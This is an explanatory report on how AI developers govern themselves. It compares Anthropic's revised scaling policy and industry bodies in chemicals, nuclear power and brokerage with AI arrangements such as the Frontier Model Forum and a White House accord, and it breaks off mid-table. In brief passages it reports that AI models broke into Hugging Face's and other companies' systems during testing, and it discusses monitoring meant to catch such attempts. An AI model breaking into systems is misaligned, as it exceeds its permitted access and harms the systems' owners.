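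Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

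OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's second commitment have opposite defaults when a developer cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic must delay only if it can establish that its rivals are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If two developers both adopted Anthropic's rule and neither could verify the other's precautions, neither would have to delay, even if both were willing to. Two developers in the same position under OpenAI's rule would both keep their safeguards.

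Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) for breaking its promise. He credits the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but argues that people had relied on it and that breaking it makes later coordination harder, among developers and between developers and governments. In a second post, he calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

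He is right about the damage to trust, and the timing made it worse. Anthropic's rules require it only to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced, so any developer that had been counting on the pause got no notice.

Anthropic's claim that pausing alone might leave the world less safe is harder to judge. In Gan's example of three competing labs, a lab that slowed down alone still made catastrophe less likely. But that model leaves out the loss Anthropic fears most, that a company that falls behind can no longer influence how others build AI. Anthropic's argument also leaves out how much an unconditional promise might encourage rivals to make one of their own. Anthropic itself credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

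Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also try a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost the company much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too would need to know how long Anthropic will wait, and it has given only a minimum.

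## How well have other industries policed themselves?

A developer that writes its own safety policy can change it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Companies can give up some of that freedom to a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry sets up to write and apply rules for its own members. American chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have tried this, with very different results.

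| | Chemical makers (Responsible Care) | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Stockbrokers (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company join? | Only to stay in the trade association | Not by law, but it would struggle to get insurance otherwise | Yes, by law |
| Who checks it? | The company itself and, since 2005, outside auditors | Visiting teams of INPO staff and people from other operators | FINRA's examiners |
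| Harshest penalty | Expulsion from the trade association | A report to the regulator, and possibly the loss of insurance | Expulsion from the business |

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. From 1980 to 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and observes that associations regulate their members only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

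The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company decide what to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by saving office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

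King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care worked without penalties. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

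Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than predicted. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on little data, since few companies joined or left during the study. The data show no sign that membership made companies better, though they do not prove the opposite.

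The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept to about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

Poor performers had a good reason to join. Suppose membership deflects public pressure, which is worth 2 to a clean company and 6 to a dirty one. Following the codes costs the clean company 1, since it already does most of what they require, and costs the dirty one 8. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the codes and gain 6. If inspectors would catch it, it would have to follow the codes and lose 2, so it stays out, while the clean company still gains 1 by joining. Checks therefore make membership a sign of good conduct, but they also leave the worst companies outside the rules unless something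 forces them to join.

Later research found that, from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16 per cent more weighted pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. The estimated reduction was about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year with one method and only 0.7 with another. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut pollution because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms their neighbours.

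The programme replied to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member also needed a certificate from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

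A likely explanation is that the auditors were certifying management systems, and a company can have an orderly system at almost any level of pollution. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by documenting its testing procedure, even if the tests themselves were poor. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later found that successful programmes had other features besides outside checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists a forum for changing the rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

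### Nuclear operators and each other's reactors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was looking for a model for oil companies, described how INPO worked.

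INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other operators for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. The inspectors look at how the staff work, including how they handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes.

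INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5 and never makes the grades public. Once a year, its president gathers the operators' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it on the spot. A plant that receives a 5 has to shut down, though by 2011 INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO announces only the sites with a 1.

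The operators' insurer does see the grades, and it charges less for sites with good ones. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual that the operators own, and it covers damage to their plants. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss ending the operator's cover. As of 2011, no operator had left.

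INPO gained this influence over time. According to slides published by CSIS, an American think tank, some members challenged it in its first five years, after which senior executives gave it more authority. The turning point came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors found employees asleep on the job. INPO's repeated warnings to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, led the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan as inadequate, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

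Nuclear operators care about each other's plants because one bad accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all other reactors also help pay if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it led to INPO's creation. That seems doubtful, since in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The fear that another accident would end the industry was probably a much stronger motive.

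The industry's record since then is good. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the oil spill commission reported that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level.

INPO's contribution to this is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Much of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when states began opening their electricity markets to competition and a few companies started buying up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked those changes to a 10 per cent gain in reactors' operating performance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*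 (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) gives the operators' own teams most of the credit.

INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had overlooked the damage for years. INPO probably made American plants safer, given how closely it watches them and how much its grades matter to their owners, but nobody can reliably measure the effect.

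### Brokers who must belong

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has served as the model for an AI standards body, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit funded by its members. Congress first authorised such associations in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

FINRA's rules cover matters such as what brokers may recommend to clients and how firms supervise their staff. Its examiners inspect firms' records, and its computers scan trading data for signs of manipulation. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time.

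Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A dishonest broker therefore can't avoid strict rules by staying out, as a polluting chemical company could by not joining its trade association. Expulsion is also much more serious, because an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA closely. It approves most of FINRA's new rules, can change existing ones and hears appeals against penalties. Even so, a federal appeals court found in November 2024 that a brokerage called Alpine Securities was likely to win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body whose decisions could close a company would probably face similar demands for government review.

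Misconduct is still common among brokers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to trace the careers of American financial advisers. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

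These figures cannot show how brokers would behave without FINRA, and the count is high partly because firms must report complaints and settlements. But they are a reason to be cautious about relying on reputation, since some firms hired the offenders even though anyone can look up an adviser's record for free.

### What the state supplied

INPO had help from government regulation that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO and described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If an operator wouldn't cooperate, INPO could refer the case to the NRC, which had the power to close the plant. Regulation also limited competition between operators, so they lost less by helping each other. Even NEIL's influence depends partly on the government, because federal rules require operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their sites after an accident.

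Responsible Care depended less on the state, but the government required factories to report their emissions. Without those reports, King and Lenox could not have shown how members performed. FINRA depends on the state the most, since the law requires brokerage firms to join and makes its penalties enforceable.

Pressure can come from sources other than the state, as the browser makers' treatment of certificate authorities shows. But voluntary schemes have done badly when governments relied on them instead of regulating. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, after the banks had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission also describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating coal ash while power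 companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

Something similar could happen in nuclear power. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chairman justifies this by citing the industry's own strong safety culture. INPO's success could weaken the regulator that helped to make it effective. Several start-ups designing new kinds of reactor are also hesitating to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme, only one had entered INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee small reactors.

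The companies most reluctant to join an industry body may also be the ones that most need watching. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the developer willing to build powerful AI fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Overconfident founders also tend to buy too little insurance, so insurers cannot discipline them unless the law makes them buy it. Responsible Care attracted poor performers because joining required little of them, but reckless developers might never join a strict body for AI.

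### The case for private standards in AI

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that voluntary private standards are the most promising way to govern AI. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards are imperfect, but think they compare well with government regulation as it exists in practice. Company engineers know the technology better than officials do, and governments struggle to hire them when a new AI PhD can earn up to $800,000 a year. Standards bodies can also revise their work faster than regulators, and companies in any country can adopt the result. If two standards compete, users can choose the better one, as they did in choosing Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for local networks.

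Many of Mueller and Yoo's successful examples come from the internet and wireless networks, where common standards are almost self-enforcing. They acknowledge that this is not true of costly safety steps, such as standards against bias, which may cost a company money without any immediate return.

One argument for self-regulation is that companies will adopt demanding standards to keep the government from imposing something worse. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program suggests that companies may instead do just enough to look responsible. The threat of regulation works better when a regulator can tell which companies have really changed, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could with help from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

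Mueller and Yoo also point out that careless developers already face lawsuits, and that having followed a recognised standard can help a company's defence. The government can also act against a company that falsely claims to follow one. Both give companies a reason to follow standards, but only if the standards are precise enough for a court to judge whether a company has met them. It would have been very hard to prove, for example, that a chemical company had failed to achieve "ongoing reduction".

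Another argument is that the public would punish companies that moved to a standards body with weaker rules. This can happen only if people can see the difference. King and Lenox warn that a common programme can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. In the chemical industry, telling them apart took a statistical study of thousands of plants, which was possible only because the law required comparable data from each plant. Mueller and Yoo themselves note that AI developers' published reports on their models vary widely in scope and often lack the detail outsiders would need.

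*Beyond Training* (2026) takes a less favourable view of self-regulation. It rates 20 measures for governing AI systems in use under four institutional settings, and finds self-regulation without independent certification the weakest. This is the only setting in which it rates any measures as blocked, and all three of those measures need a trusted outsider to confirm what a company says about its system. The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, and the paper says that an industry consortium with independent auditors or accredited laboratories could do better.

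Mueller and Yoo's point about expertise is stronger, and INPO's example supports it. INPO matches industry pay, which a government agency can rarely afford to do, and borrows experienced people from its members. AI developers could fund a body in the same way, but they would find it harder to lend each other inspectors. Nuclear operators use similar technology and compete little, whereas frontier developers are direct rivals, and an engineer on loan could learn a great deal about a rival in two weeks of inspecting it. A federation of AI developers would probably need to rely much more on permanent inspectors than INPO does.

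## What have AI developers agreed with each other so far?

AI developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) yet. They have agreed most readily on technical standards, which benefit every company that adopts them. On safety, they have mostly promised to police themselves, and they have not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

### Connecting AI models to other software

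An AI agent needs other software to do most useful work. To arrange a meeting, for example, it has to read a calendar and send invitations. Suppose five companies each offer one agent, and each agent has to work with 200 services. If every pairing needed its own connector, programmers would have to write 1,000. With a common format, each agent and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 205.

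The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a format of this kind. When someone asks an assistant to book a meeting, the assistant's app contacts a program called an MCP server, which the calendar company might run. The server sends back a list of tasks it can perform, such as finding a free hour or creating an event, and the details it needs for each. The model picks a task and fills in the details. The app then passes the request to the server, which creates the event and sends a confirmation.

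Each company makes its own sensitive decisions. The assistant's developer decides which servers the assistant may contact and whether the user must approve an action first. The calendar company decides which requests to accept. Neither has to tell anyone how it trained or tested a model.

ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026) reports that the main MCP software kits have almost 500 million downloads a month. This figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Growth inside a single product is better evidence. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT triggered 98 times as many MCP requests in August 2026 as in January, so OpenAI now relies on a standard that one of its closest rivals invented.

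A company that adopts a rival's format normally risks the rival changing the format to suit its own needs. Anthropic addressed this in December 2025 by giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls its budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide on technical changes.

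The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations on 22 October, among them Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. It had 247 in mid-August, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). Anyone can use MCP without joining, so the member count is a better measure of how many organisations want a say in the foundation's work than of how many use it.

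Companies can still compete over whose format becomes the common one. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) describes one of the new projects, Open Responses, which OpenAI contributed and which gives apps a common way to send requests to different companies' models and receive the answers. Its design draws on OpenAI's own interface, so rivals probably have to adapt more than OpenAI does, but OpenAI's customers will find it easier to switch to those rivals.

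A related standard, the Agent Name Service, is for identifying AI agents. A bank that receives a request from an agent has no standard way to confirm whom the agent represents. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, from It's FOSS, explains that the service ties each agent to a web domain that its operator controls, using certificates and a public log much like those for websites. The bank still decides what the agent may do. Three of the five steering committee members work for GoDaddy, but the project's charter requires an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

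None of this makes a model safe. A developer can follow MCP fully and still release a dangerous model, and a badly behaved agent can do more damage with access to more tools.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest standing safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and announced it jointly in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Meta and Amazon joined the following year. By July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

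The Frontier Model Forum gives itself three jobs: identifying best practices that can become standards, supporting research, and helping people share information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information of three kinds:

- weaknesses in their models, such as tricks that get past the safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to misuse a model
- dangerous capabilities that a model has shown

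Members' reasons for sharing vary greatly with the type of information. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other models too, so the company that finds it loses little by warning the others and gains if they return the favour. Reporting a dangerous capability is harder, because it also shows rivals how far the company has got. A report of a serious failure could reach customers or a court. Members might therefore share many tricks but very few reports of failures.

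The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed further incidents since then. All four belong to the forum and may have told one another about such incidents earlier, but the public heard about most of them only after the Hugging Face break-in became well known.

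The forum is useful mainly as a channel between companies that already want to cooperate. It has announced no penalty for a member that does not tell the others about a failure.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft sent representatives to the White House that day but did not sign.

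The accord fits on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The text contains no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met White House officials on 3 December.

| What each company promised in September | What it agreed to do by a set date |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
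| An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee all this | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The White House's wording leaves some room for delay. The companies only "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work either.

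A more serious weakness is that the auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one developer wants its monitoring to catch 99 per cent of a model's attempts to break into other computers, and another wants to catch only 60 per cent. Both could pass their audits, although the second would miss 40 times as many attempts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were in much the same position, and their certificates made no detectable difference.

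The timetable doesn't help. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This could be the most valuable part of the accord, because a common minimum would make the six companies' audits comparable. The meetings would also bring rivals together to discuss how they run their businesses, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns.

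Many AI developers depend on Nvidia's chips, so under a stronger arrangement Nvidia might be able to discipline a reckless developer, as browser makers discipline certificate authorities. The accord Nvidia signed gives it no such role, and it makes the same promises about its own models as the other signatories do about theirs.

The accord contains no penalties. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step in many ways.

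The government might still penalize a company that ignored the accord. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now controls releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit authority from Congress. If so, officials could delay the next model from a company that had broken its promises. But nobody has announced such a penalty, so it is a poor deterrent because companies cannot tell which breaches would lead to it.

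Legislation may eventually make the companies' promises compulsory, much as brokers must follow FINRA's rules. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring reports that California has passed laws on validating AI auditors, that Illinois has legislated for safety audits, and that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many elements with the accord.

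### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, including skill at cyberattacks, biology and deception. According to TechCentral, developers would fund the body and the US government would back it, as with FINRA. Independent members would hold a majority on its board.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

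The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the idea, and Musk called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Amodei wanted something stronger and had argued in June for a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

By September the plan had lost its government backing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information, a technology news site, reported that the three companies were preparing to set up their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

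The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports do not explain how it would enforce them. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October a news aggregator reported that it had formally launched, but by early December no stronger source had confirmed this. The organisers are the only companies known to be involved.

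Without government backing, the Standards Authority would resemble FINRA much less than its founders intended, because a developer could ignore it, or leave after a bad report, and keep selling its models.

The authority could still fix the main weakness of the White House accord. If all six signatories chose auditors that the authority had certified, and those auditors applied its standards, a pass would mean roughly the same thing at every company. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI would have to agree, and the accord lets each of them hire other auditors.

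Hassabis's plan also left open how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models. A legal requirement could at least have kept untested models off the American market, which a private authority can't do.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

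The promise to send alerts is probably the more useful one. Sending an alert takes little effort, and it can reach governments as well as rivals, which may help a country prepare for an attack that a company has noticed first. But the signatories would need to agree on what counts as serious. If each decides for itself, a company could stay silent about an embarrassing incident and claim it wasn't serious. The phrase "where appropriate" creates the same problem for testing.

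Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the White House accord and the Paris Call is patchy. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though Google and Meta signed the accord and belong to the forum. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, and xAI signed the accord but does not belong to the forum. Of the six AI developers named here, only Anthropic and OpenAI are in all three.

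This makes it easier for companies to find some rules they can accept, as Cihon and colleagues' account of forum shopping would suggest. It also lets a company appear committed to safety without accepting the promise it finds most inconvenient.

### A joint warning about encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI have also coordinated without a standing body. On 5 December 2026 they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards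 to the first half of 2027.

Rivals should find this kind of restraint fairly easy. Both companies depend on encryption, and either would face heavy blame if criminals used a method it had published. The main temptation was probably to announce the discovery first and take the credit. A joint statement removed that temptation by letting them share the credit.

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. CNA reports that at the meeting about the accord on 3 December, officials and the six companies repeated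 the government's view that recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said instead that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

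Their silence will protect people only until someone else makes the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may soon do so too, and it won't have promised anything. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

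### Scoring the arrangements

The table below scores each arrangement on the five parts of a design. A score of 2 means the public terms are specific enough for an outsider to check, 1 means they are vague or incomplete, and 0 means the parties have announced nothing. The scores are judgements.

| Arrangement | Rules | Membership | Monitoring | Penalties | Exit and severance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
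| Model Context Protocol | 2 | 2 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Frontier Model Forum | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White House accord | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standards Authority (planned) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Call | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint cryptography statement | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MCP needs no monitoring or penalties because a shared format is almost self-enforcing. The cryptography statement comes close to a 2 for its rules because outsiders could partly check whether a company has moved to new encryption by a set date, but its promises about access and safeguards are much vaguer.

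The accord gets 1 for monitoring because each company has to hire an auditor, but the auditor doesn't have to tell the public or the other signatories what it finds. If an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring of its models has been switched off for weeks, it reports this to a committee of that company's board. The other five companies may never hear of it, in which case they can't respond.

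The empty column for exit and severance is easier to overlook. A signatory could withdraw from the accord without notice the day before an unfavourable audit. The signatories also haven't said when they would cut off a member that stays but breaks its promises. They may have avoided the subject because they give each other so little. A company that left the accord would lose little except some public goodwill, unlike one that leaves the patent foundation SAIL early.

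### Should developers slow down together?

None of these arrangements limits how fast a developer may work. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

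Amodei went further in two essays. In his September call for a slowdown, he warned of "loss of control" over AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

In November Amodei called for legislation that would include the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. It would also require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their offices, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

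The waiting period is meant to let people examine a model before developers use it to help build its successor. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 180 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each new model out of its research for a third to a half of that time, while a rival that ignored the rule would have its own new model's help throughout. A developer that waited alone would be like the player that complies while the other skips, which is a good reason to want a law. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying by itself would take up only about 8 per cent of the cycle.

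David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. This criticism fits the outside tests and resident evaluators better than the waiting period. A small company may have to pay almost as much for the tests and evaluators as a large one, and can afford it less. The waiting period would most restrict whichever company had just built the strongest model, and would give the others time to catch up.

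Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he blamed the September calls for a slowdown on "negative forces". Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that no agreement to slow down would hold if the danger were small. But developers themselves have reported models that broke into other companies' computers. Those incidents make it hard to dismiss the worry as an invention, though they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

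Under the accord that Huang, Zuckerberg and the other leaders signed, by contrast, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg defended this approach. He wrote that internal controls and several layers of audits should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Companies can start on such controls at once, without agreeing with their rivals on how fast to develop AI. If the controls work well enough, a common limit might be unnecessary.

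Amodei signed the accord too, so a company can support both. But internal controls take time to build and test, and a company in a close race has a reason to rush them. In Gan's example of three competing labs, a common rule on speed reduced the danger far more than extra spending on safety did, though somebody would have to enforce it.

Developers in other countries also make coordination harder. TechCentral describes the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as closing in on the frontier. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from giving many people access to AI rather than from putting up technological barriers. If Zhipu were six months behind and kept working while the leaders waited 90 days, the leaders could lose half their lead. They might accept that once, but they would be much less likely to accept it with every new model.

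Even discussing a common pace carries a legal risk in the United States. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The September endorsements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because a general call to slow down includes no speed, starting date or way to check compliance. Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait are more specific, but the company chose them on its own.

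## How could developers check one another and penalise a breach?

Frontier developers have agreed on almost no way to monitor each other. How hard it would be depends on what they want to check.

| What others want to check | Who could see a breach | How soon |
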